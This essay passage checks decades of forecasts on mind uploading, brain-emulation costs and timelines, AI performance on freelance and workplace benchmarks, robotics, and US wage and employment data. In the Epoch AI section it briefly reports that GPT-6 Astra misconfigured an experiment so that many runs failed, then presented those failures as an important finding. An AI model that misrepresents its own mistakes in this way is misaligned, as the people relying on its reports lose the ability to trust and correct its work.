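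The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the boldest dates. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999), a review of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, quotes him as saying that by 2029 we would be able to scan someone's brain, record "every salient detail relevant to its processing of information" and re-create those processes in a computer. He said this would be "a routine occurrence" by 2040. The reviewer also lists predictions from the book that we would have the resolution, speed and bandwidth to scan an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, and that people would be able to copy themselves into computers by the 2030s. Kurzweil also gave 2040 in a *Forbes* interview, which a contributor signing as Hal quoted on the Extropians list.

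In a September 1998 post to the list, Bostrom argued that a "general assembler", a nanotechnology machine for building things molecule by molecule, would arrive in the first half of the twenty-first century and would make it possible to upload humans. He gave no separate date for uploads.

Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) describes a small market in which members of this nanotechnology organisation could bet real money on whether anyone would make an upload before 2030. The highest bid for a coupon that would pay 100 if it happened was 20, and the lowest price at which anyone would sell one was 60, which implied a chance between 20% and 60%. Members also put the chance that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload at 52% to 55%. Few people were betting, and they added only $1,300 to the whole market that year.

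### Worm, fly, mouse and human

To map a brain's wiring, researchers slice dead brain tissue, photograph the slices, use software to trace each neuron through them, and correct the software's mistakes. They record activity in living animals, using electrodes or proteins that make neurons glow when they fire. They then build a model and adjust it until its neurons behave like the real ones.

The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the doctor who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, reports that researchers have since completely mapped the wiring of nine more worms. But nobody has recorded the activity of all the neurons in a worm. The best recordings cover about half of them when the worm can't move, and less than a third when it can. A crawling worm is hard to record because it swings its head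 by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Models based on the wiring, with a simulated body attached, reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, but not all of them.

Researchers spent five years digitising the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used that wiring to build a model of the whole brain. Each model neuron's firing rate depends on its inputs, the strength of its connections, and whether each connection excites or inhibits it. The group sent artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming.

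That is an impressive result for a model that began with little more than a wiring diagram, and it shows that wiring alone can explain a simple reflex-like response. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain stayed silent so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and that the model didn't fly, court, learn or sing. A copy of a particular fly would also need that fly's memories and the quirks that set it apart from other flies.

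The larval zebrafish may offer a better test, because researchers can record its activity and map its wiring in the same animal. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva during various tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The team published the activity data in March 2025 as a benchmark for models that predict what the neurons will do next. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and correcting the wiring map has taken the most work.

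Research on mice is far behind research on flies. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. Researchers have recorded activity and traced wiring in the same cubic millimetre of mouse brain, but were still correcting the tracing when Schons wrote. The models he describes cover only parts of the mouse brain, such as 50,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

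In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours to simulate. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Strout had noted in 1997 that MRI could show details about 1 millimetre across in a human head, while uploading seemed to need 1 to 10 nanometres, at least 100,000 times finer. The Fudan model also had only 600 connections per neuron, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real brain.

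Neither the fly model nor the Fudan model is close to being an upload. The fly model has real wiring but reproduces only a small part of a fly's behaviour, and the Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain without being wired like one.

### Why data holds the work back

A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times the number of neurons in a worm. If processing power were the main obstacle, someone could have emulated a worm before Hanson wrote his essay. Schons blames a lack of measurements. Even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable settings, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. At 10,000 settings per neuron, researchers would have to determine 700 billion settings to model a mouse brain.

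In the 1980s researchers could record perhaps five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. They can now record a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human, which are 700 and 860,000 times the current best rate.

The measurement rate has doubled about every 2.8 years since the 1980s. If that continued, it would reach a whole mouse brain around 2050 and a human one around 2080. These dates may be too early, since light penetrates only a little way into brain tissue and every electrode damages the tissue it passes through. For large brains, Schons expects researchers to increasingly infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which they can study after death. He calls this speculative, and Zanichelli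 and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.

More recordings wouldn't be enough, either. If two neurons always fire together, one might be driving the other, or a third might be driving both, and a model with the wrong arrangement could fit the recordings just as well. Researchers can tell the difference by switching one neuron off and watching the other. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that models need many such experiments as well as passive recordings.

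In the 1990s, people who wrote about uploading often concentrated on the brain's wiring. Bostrom (1998), in a draft FAQ for the Extropians, described uploading as scanning a brain's synaptic structure and then running the same computations on a computer. But a wiring map records a dead brain at a single moment. A microscope can show some of what a connection was doing. Merkle noted in 1989 that connections that excite a neuron usually look different from those that inhibit it, and that one study had found visible differences between the same connection in trained and untrained sea snails. Such clues might reveal how strong a connection was when the animal died, but not how much stronger it would have become after another hour of practice, because many different learning rules could have left it in the same state.

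To find the rule, researchers have to watch the same connections in a living brain before, during and after learning, and then check that the rule also works for other kinds of neuron. Strout described how an upload without such a rule would be stuck in a kind of amnesia, keeping its old memories but unable to form new ones or learn new skills. A company could restart the upload every morning and get a day's work out of it, but it would never learn a new job, so it would be much less useful than the contract lawyer in Hanson's example.

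Computer hardware is still one of the constraints. Schons estimates that even with the simplest possible neurons, a simulation would need about 20 graphics chips for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain, and the memory problem would still slow the human simulation down. Faster chips would not help researchers work out what the simulation's settings should be, though.

### What a map costs

Mapping the first worm's neurons cost about $5 million, or $16,500 per neuron. For small animals such as flies and larval fish, the cost has fallen to about $100 per neuron. A person takes 20 to 30 minutes to correct the tracing of a fly neuron, but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and branches more. At those rates, correcting the tracing of a whole mouse brain would take about 50,000 times as much work as for a fly brain, or 1.4 million people working full-time for a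 year.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of a complete map of a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Correction would therefore cost $100 to $300 per neuron, so the Trust must already have assumed that each one would take much less than 40 hours.

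Three newer methods could bring the cost down. One swells the tissue to twenty times its normal width with a polymer similar to the one in nappies. A light microscope can't separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart, but in the swollen tissue that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original brain, the resolution Merkle wanted from electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, so that researchers can tell neurons apart by staining them in different colours. Merkle had suggested colour-coding neurons in 1989, if someone could develop a dozen or so distinct stains. Google Research trained its tracing program, PATHFINDER, on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The program rejects joins that don't look like a real neuron, and it cuts the human work about eightyfold.

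Schons first says that these advances open a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million, but he later puts the first map in the low hundreds of millions and each one after that in the tens of millions. The higher figure for the first map is easier to believe. An eightyfold cut would reduce Wellcome's figure for correction to between $90 million and $260 million, and adding its figure for imaging would bring the total to about $290 million to $560 million. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging.

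| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Wiring of a human brain, between 1999 and 2009 | Under $1 billion |
| Wellcome, 2023 | Wiring of a mouse brain | $7 billion to $21 billion |
| Schons, 2026 | Wiring of a first mouse brain | $100 million, or low hundreds of millions |
| Schons, 2026 | Wiring of a first human brain | About $100 billion |
| Schons, 2026 | First emulation of a human brain, by the late 2040s | Tens of billions |

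The $100 billion figure for a wiring map is a simple extrapolation from the mouse at today's equipment prices. An emulation needs such a map and much else, so the lower figure for an emulation makes sense only if mapping gets several times cheaper over the next twenty years. That would be a smaller improvement than the one between the worm and the fly.

Merkle got the price of computing about right. He forecast a hundredfold fall per decade, which means halving every 18 months, slightly slower than the actual pace since 1990. He was much too optimistic about microscopes. Wellcome estimates that 20 microscopes would collect 500 petabytes in five years. At that rate, if each cube takes one byte, one microscope would need about 270,000 years to photograph Merkle's human brain, while his plan allowed 3,000 microscope-years. Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital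 Space*, written before anyone had mapped a fly's brain, gives a much higher figure for cubes of the same size: a million electron microscopes working for ten years.

But Merkle's bigger mistake was about software. He budgeted for hardly any human labour because he expected computers to trace the neurons. More than thirty years later, Wellcome expected that having people correct the computers' tracing would cost at least 23 times as much as the imaging.

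### Today's estimates

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which set out the steps and the levels of detail that an emulation might need. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data per second from a brain as they could then, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when a brain will be emulated.

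People often credit the roadmap with a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. That number comes from a simulation that Sandberg ran six years later. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one, the program drew a random level of detail for the emulation, a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion for the computing, and a future path for computer prices. It also drew a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning would start, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. An emulation can't arrive until the slowest part is ready, so

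arrival year = the latest of (hardware year, scanning year, neuroscience year).

A quarter of the successful futures had an emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had one before 2040.

These percentages leave out every future in which emulation never arrives. In a fifth of Sandberg's futures, computers never became powerful enough, so the chance of an emulation by 2064 across all his futures was about 40%. Sandberg also assumed that emulation is possible in principle and that researchers can eventually learn to turn a scan into a working model. With an older set of computer prices, the median moved to 2059, but emulation never arrived in about half of the futures. Sandberg described the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses, and said readers should be very skeptical of the results.

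Sandberg's model also differs from the recent evidence on the main obstacle. Hardware was the last piece to arrive in 56% of the model's successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If measurements and learning rules are really the main obstacle, the neuroscience date matters most, and Sandberg called that the hardest part to estimate. A late breakthrough in neuroscience would also make the eventual change more sudden, because computers would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime. Hanson gave the same reason when he discussed bans.

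Schons gives earlier dates. He thinks that with about $100 million, researchers could accurately emulate a brain with under a million neurons within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation runs to the end of the century.

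Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would model a typical brain, without any one person's memories. Hanson's lawyer is valuable because she already knows contract law. A generic brain would have to learn it, which brings back the problem of learning rules. Schons treats copying a whole identity as a further and more speculative step, so his late-2040s date doesn't apply to uploads, and he gives no other date for them.

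AI could speed all of this up, as it already has for tracing neurons. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, since chemistry and physics limit the speed of much of the laboratory work. That is a good reason to be sceptical of very early dates. It applies less to working out a neuron's activity from its structure, because much of that work happens on a computer once researchers have collected the right examples.

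Other brain scientists are less hopeful about the near future. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies perception. He fully expects uploading to happen one day but says "we're nowhere close".

### Scoring the dates

| Forecast | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989: computers trace every neuron in a 100-micron cube without help | About 1999 | Failed |
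| Merkle, 1989: wiring of a human brain for under $1 billion | 1999 to 2009 | Failed |
| Merkle, 1989: complete wiring of a human brain | In "a few decades" | Open, very likely to fail |
| Strout, 1997: uploading is at least many decades away | No year given | Open, right so far |
| Strout, 1997: the first uploaded creature is an invertebrate | None | Untested |
| Bostrom, 1998: general assemblers arrive and make uploads possible | Assemblers by 2050, no date for uploads | Open |
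| Kurzweil, 1999: the means to scan an entire human brain | 2020 to 2025 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999: scanning and re-creating someone's brain | 2029 | Open, very likely to fail |
| Kurzweil, 1999: people can copy themselves into computers | 2030s | Open, very likely to fail |
| Kurzweil, 1999: this is routine | 2040 | Open, very likely to fail |
| Foresight market, 2000: 20% to 60% chance of an upload | Before 2030 | Open |

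Microscopes arguably had the resolution to scan a human brain by 2025, but they lacked the speed Kurzweil also forecast, since one machine would need hundreds of thousands of years to scan one brain. For the 2029 forecast to come true, researchers would have to go from part of a mouse brain to a particular person's whole brain in about three years.

Merkle's "few decades" is too vague for a firm verdict. If he meant three, the deadline passed in 2019. Even if he meant five, someone would have to map a human brain by 2039, within a few years of the first complete map of a mouse brain.

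If nobody makes an upload before 2030, a bettor at the low end of the market's range, who gave it a 20% chance, will have a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better). A bettor at the high end, who gave it 60%, will score 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by treating it as a coin toss.

Strout's main forecast was much safer, because it could fail only if uploads came early. His forecast that an invertebrate would almost certainly come first was riskier. Schons expects the first small brain that researchers master to be that of the zebrafish, a vertebrate. Its larva is transparent enough for researchers to see nearly every neuron at work under a microscope, which may matter more than having the fewest neurons.

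## Tests of whether machines can do human jobs

No laboratory is close to making an upload, but Hanson's 1998 wage forecasts apply just as well to AI. In his model, wages fall once machines can do most jobs more cheaply than people can. Since 2025 several groups have tested how close AI is to that point by giving it real or realistic work and grading the results as a client or an employer would.

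### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each included a written brief, the freelancer's starting files and the finished work. On average the projects had taken 29 hours and cost $633. One freelancer had spent 60 hours making a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds from photographs.

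Six AI agents, programs that carry out a task by themselves, then attempted the projects from the same briefs. Three people compared each result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those projects were worth $1,720 in total, out of a possible $143,991, so Manus mostly completed the cheaper ones. The graders marked 46% of the agents' results as poor quality and 36% as incomplete. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes mostly involved sound, images, written reports and charts made with code.

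Thirteen months later, the best score was 41.3%, which the AI company Anthropic reported for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also reported scores of about 21% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 2025 figure may have been a little too low. Brand and Burnham explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the agents in the first round had only an hour per project and very little useful software. The testers later fixed much of this, but the best score in February 2026 was still 4%. Most of the tenfold rise since then probably comes from better models.

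Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need physical labour, teamwork or conversations with the client, and ended up with 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work.

Scores also vary a lot with the kind of work. In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the freelance projects and 30% on APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 occupations, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as an expert's 74% of the time, although those tasks take a person about seven hours. The time a job takes is therefore a poor guide to the size of the human advantage. APEX-Agents is the closest of the three tests to the work of Hanson's contract lawyer, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a top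 score of 75.5% on a revised version.

### Trying to replace a research group's staff

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether six models could do its employees' work. It gave them 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart write in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

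*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the group's requirements on average. The researchers count that as failure, because a colleague would still have had to find and fix mistakes in every task. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

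Epoch tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models, though, analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

The complete failure in November resulted partly from how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will always look unready on the test.

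An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress. Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements. A model that meets each one 90% of the time gets everything right in only 12% of attempts. At 97% it succeeds in just over half, and at 99% in 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a small improvement on each one could take a model from nearly useless to fairly reliable.

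The freelance and Epoch results are compatible. A freelance project comes with a clear brief and all the necessary files, while many of Epoch's tasks require someone to judge what is worth doing. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

New employees also get better at their jobs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for July 2026 describes a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. This makes them similar to Strout's upload with amnesia. AI companies partly make up for this by releasing a better-trained model every few months.

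### Helping a worker or replacing one

In randomised trials at work, a person stays in charge of the job, so the trials measure how much AI helps rather than whether it can do the job alone. In a 2025 trial, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, product-development problems to solve alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it.

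AI doesn't always help, and workers can misjudge whether it has. In another 2025 trial, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Both trials used much weaker models than today's, so the size of the effects is out of date.

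If a trial shows that workers are more productive with AI, that is evidence that AI complements them. When a designer finishes twelve projects a month with AI instead of ten, rival studios have a reason to bid up her pay. If AI finishes a project by itself to a client's satisfaction, that is evidence that AI can substitute for her, because no studio will pay her much more for the same work than the AI costs.

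AI can eliminate jobs even when it complements workers. Five designers with AI can do the work that six did without it, so one could lose their job if clients don't want more projects. The Procter & Gamble result could likewise lead a company to give each problem to one person instead of two.

Brand and Burnham expected that even AI with very high scores on these tests would change professions without fully automating them. People would spend less time doing the work and more time planning it, handing it to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already did.

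### The price of an acceptable result

Hanson's condition depends on price as well as ability, and failures cost money too. A client who tries AI first pays for the attempt and for someone to check it, and then hires a person if the result is no good. If *p* is the chance of an acceptable result,

expected cost = AI cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × human price

This is cheaper than hiring a person straight away when

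AI cost + checking cost < p × human price.

For an average $633 project, the expected saving before the cost of checking was about $16 when the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. At 41.3% it is $261, assuming AI is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones. The graders in the Remote Labor Index took 11 minutes to judge a result, which would cost about $10 at $50 an hour, so in 2025 checking alone would have used up most of the saving. A real client might need longer, because the graders could compare the result with a professional's version.

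Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (word fragments) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. If a project required it to read 10 million tokens and write 1 million, the attempt would cost $120, or about $130 with checking. That is well below the $261 limit for an average project. But half of the projects cost $200 or less, and for a $200 project the limit is only $83, so the client would do better to hire a person.

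Mazeika and colleagues' own price measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it acceptably. In October 2025 it was close to zero. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it makes AI look better than it would to a client.

Other evidence on price is mixed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. But Astra scored 17 points lower on Epoch's tasks, and a cheap attempt can become expensive if an employee has to fix it.

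AI is also getting faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task for the new model and 65.7% at 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the time by the score gives about 55 minutes per success, down from 114.

In Hanson's economic model, enough computers can match a person at any job. But no number of computers is enough for work that AI can't yet do, so cheaper hardware makes no difference there. A better AI model can then bring the cost of that work below a person's wage almost at once. The border between human and machine jobs may therefore move in jumps as companies release new AI models, instead of steadily as computing gets cheaper.

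In December 2026 machines still can't do most jobs at any price. Hanson's condition for falling wages hasn't been met, so his forecast is untested.

### AI is far ahead of uploads

The forecast that uploads would come before human-level AI looks much less likely to come true. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. They also wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, which took them 30 hours.

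Nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain, but Epoch AI and METR have tested AI models by letting them work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were getting harder to measure.

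Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and answers "almost". His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

Hanson set a higher bar in 1994. He compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as yourself, and wrote that there would then be hardly any point in working except for pleasure. AI has not reached that level, so his forecast that a person would be uploaded first is technically untested. But even Schons's optimistic date for emulating a generic human brain is the late 2040s, so the forecast will almost certainly fail.

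The forecast relied on a guess that AI would progress too slowly to take the early uploads' jobs, which has already proved wrong. One of those jobs was mathematics, and an upload looking for work as a mathematician today would have to compete with AI.

### Janitors, programmers and Moravec's robots

Hanson's note that janitors' jobs "should be safer longer" than programmers' has held up much better. A year earlier, Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) had given a timetable that implied the opposite order. It predicted four generations of "universal" robots, which would run different programs for different jobs.

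| Generation | Date | Computing power (million instructions a second) | New ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000 to 2010 | 1,000 | Moving around and handling everyday objects | Failed |
| Second | 2010 to 2020 | 30,000 | Learning on the job | Failed |
| Third | 2020 to 2030 | 1 million | Simulating its surroundings and imitating people | Open |
| Fourth | 2030 to 2040 | 3 million | Reasoning, with the general competence of a person | Open |

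In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec dated the four generations to 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040, so the first two forecasts have failed in that version too.

Moravec expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to start in factories, warehouses and offices and then become cheap enough for some homes, perhaps with a housecleaning program included. Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners by 2010, but these couldn't climb stairs or pick up a cup. He expected the learning robots of the 2010s to work everywhere and possibly become the largest industry on earth. Ordinary personal computers passed 1,000 million instructions a second well before 2010, so by his own estimate, computing power wasn't what held robots back.

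Manufacturers are only now trying to make humanlike robots in large numbers. Linford reports in *XPeng's humanoid line marks a manufacturing threshold* (2026) that IRON, a robot made by the Chinese carmaker XPeng, walked off its own production line in September 2026. That is much easier than cleaning an office full of unfamiliar objects. XPeng aimed to begin mass production by the end of the year, about 16 years after the latest date Moravec gave for mass-produced universal robots.

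Moravec had explained why robots might be slow to improve. In the early 1970s, programs could reason roughly as well as college freshmen, but robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He pointed out that animals had been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning is easier for a machine than seeing and moving.

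Even so, Moravec thought the fastest way to solve the hardest problems in AI was to build robots that had to see and move, and he didn't expect robots to understand ordinary language until the 2030s. He was right about which abilities were harder, but language and reasoning came from models without bodies rather than from the robots he expected.

Moravec's date for automated programming was much better. He predicted that by 2025 factory supercomputers would take a goal, such as assembling a robot from its design, and write a complicated control program to achieve it. AI now writes programs from a description of what someone wants, though he expected the computers to use formal logic. His dates put cleaning robots at least 15 years before automated programming, but automated programming came first.

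Hanson's note is untested for uploads, but so far it is right about AI without a good body. Differences in pay may also be a reason. If a janitor earns $35,000 a year and a programmer $130,000, a machine that replaces the programmer can cost nearly four times as much and still save money. Companies would have a strong reason to automate programming first even if good robot bodies were cheap.

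## Wages and employment since the 1990s

Hanson forecast in 1998 that wages would rise while machines did few jobs and fall once they did most. AI can now do some paid work for less than people charge, but it is still far from doing most jobs, so wage statistics can test only the first half of his forecast. They are a stricter test of forecasts by 1990s writers who expected work to disappear sooner.

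### Who expected what

Hanson expected wages to rise with output per person at first and then fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in his example. He gave no date for the change.

Moravec paid more attention to jobs than to wages. In 1993 he described how each wave of automation since the industrial revolution had left fewer people working, and in different jobs, until shorter hours spread the remaining work around. He expected robots in the twenty-first century to take over so much work that sharing out the rest would leave people with a working day of "practically zero". Most people might then earn a living by amusing each other. Since robots wouldn't buy any of these services, money would pile up in the automated industries. He proposed taxing those industries and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth", so that everyone would receive a pension.

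In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec expected machines to take over research, engineering, marketing and executive decisions by about 2040, and to do all human work as early as 2050, according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999). The publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Blackwell's reprints, mentions a period of "massive, unprecedented unemployment" before people settle into a comfortable automated economy. Moravec wrote more cautiously in *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article from the same year, that our descendants would probably "cease to work in the sense that we do now".

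The social critic Jeremy Rifkin thought jobs were already disappearing. His 1995 book *The End of Work* describes a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs", according to a page of the same name from the Foundation on Economic Trends, which he founded. In *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, a Mother Jones article from the same year, he listed factory workers, secretaries, salesclerks, bank tellers, telephone operators, librarians and middle managers among the occupations "destined for virtual extinction". He thought automation could displace up to 90 million workers in a US labour force of 124 million.

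Soon after the 1996 US election, Rifkin told Harris in an interview, *Jeremy Rifkin*, that people in most of these occupations would probably find their jobs gone in five years. He expected the "virtual elimination of the blue-collar factory worker from world history" by 2020, with less than 2% of the world's workers still on traditional assembly lines.

Workers displaced by machines had moved from farms to factories, and later from factories to offices. Rifkin argued that by the 1990s all three were automating at once, and that the new jobs for engineers, scientists and consultants would be too few to absorb everyone. His argument didn't require machines as capable as people. After a television debate with him, the economist Laura Tyson argued that new products would create new kinds of work, as the car had done. Rifkin found this compelling but suspected that nearly workerless factories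 would make the new products. In *Technology and the Work Force*, Jonas (1997) answered that technology was changing the skills workers needed, not ending work.

### Rifkin's deadlines

In his shortest-term forecast, Rifkin expected the US economy to fall into a deep recession before the 1996 election, but it kept growing until 2001.

His five-year deadline passed in about 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers Third Quarter 2026* (2026) shows 12.7 million Americans still working full-time in office and administrative support, 9.2 million in sales and 7.1 million in production jobs such as assembling and machining. Across all occupations, 122 million people work full-time for an employer, nearly as many as the whole labour force Rifkin was worried about. That figure excludes part-time and self-employed workers.

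He was right about some occupations. Telephone operators have almost disappeared, and companies employ far fewer secretaries. He was also right that factory work would shrink as a share of American employment. He quoted the management writer Peter Drucker's estimate that 12% of US workers would be on the factory floor ten years later, and by 2006 manufacturers employed only about 10% of US payroll workers, even counting office staff. But production jobs are still about 6% of full-time employment in the United States, and many of the lost jobs went to factories abroad, so factory workers were not close to being eliminated in 2020.

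The unemployment rate can hide a decline in work because it leaves out people who have stopped looking. Rifkin called them "the missing men" and put their number at six million. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) gives some support for this concern. Its figure for American men of prime working age falls from about 97% in the 1950s to about 88%. The post describes this as the share of men with jobs, but the labour force participation rate also includes men looking for work.

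That decline began decades before Rifkin's book, and women's employment grew for much of the same period. For men and women together, about 81.5% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in 2000 and about 80.5% in 2025. Employment rose across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where about 65% of people aged 15 to 64 had a job in 2000 and about 72% in 2025. According to strategy+business' *The End of Work Revisited*, Rifkin later restated his forecast as rising productivity with falling employment, but so far both have risen.

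Working hours have not collapsed either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026) reports weekly and hourly pay for production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up most of the private workforce. Dividing their weekly pay by their hourly pay gives a working week of 33.8 hours in January 2026, less than an hour shorter than in the late 1990s. This also supports Hanson's 1994 forecast that most people would keep working as long as AI fell short of human level.

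### What happened to pay

*Employed full time* (2026), a table on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the inflation-adjusted median weekly pay of full-time US employees. In 1982–84 dollars, it rose 19%, from $314 in 1995 to $374 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the late 1990s and after 2014. Pay in 2014 was almost the same as in 1979.

Average pay has grown a little faster. Production and nonsupervisory workers earned an average of $10.00 an hour in January 2026 (in 1982–84 dollars), 1.5% more than a year earlier and roughly a quarter more than in 1998.

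The table shows what the median full-time employee would have earned in the third quarter of 2026 if the fall in wages that Hanson forecast had begun in different years. All figures are in 2026 dollars.

| Year the fall begins | Weekly pay at the start | Weekly pay in 2026 if it halved every two years | Actual weekly pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,075 | 7 cents | $1,239 |
| 2012 | $1,122 | $9 | $1,239 |
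| 2022 | $1,212 | $303 | $1,239 |
| 2024 | $1,242 | $621 | $1,239 |
| 2025 | $1,259 | $890 | $1,239 |

A fall in wages that began in 2024 would have cut pay to about $710 if computer prices halved every 2.5 years, the slower pace used earlier to update Hanson's example. Nothing like this has happened to the typical worker, but this doesn't count against Hanson because he never said the fall would have started by now.

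The latest figure is slightly worse than the ones before it. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, median pay rose 1.5% while prices rose 3.5%. In the year to the second quarter, pay rose 4.6% and prices 3.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers Second Quarter 2026* (2026). The decline could easily be noise, or the result of higher inflation.

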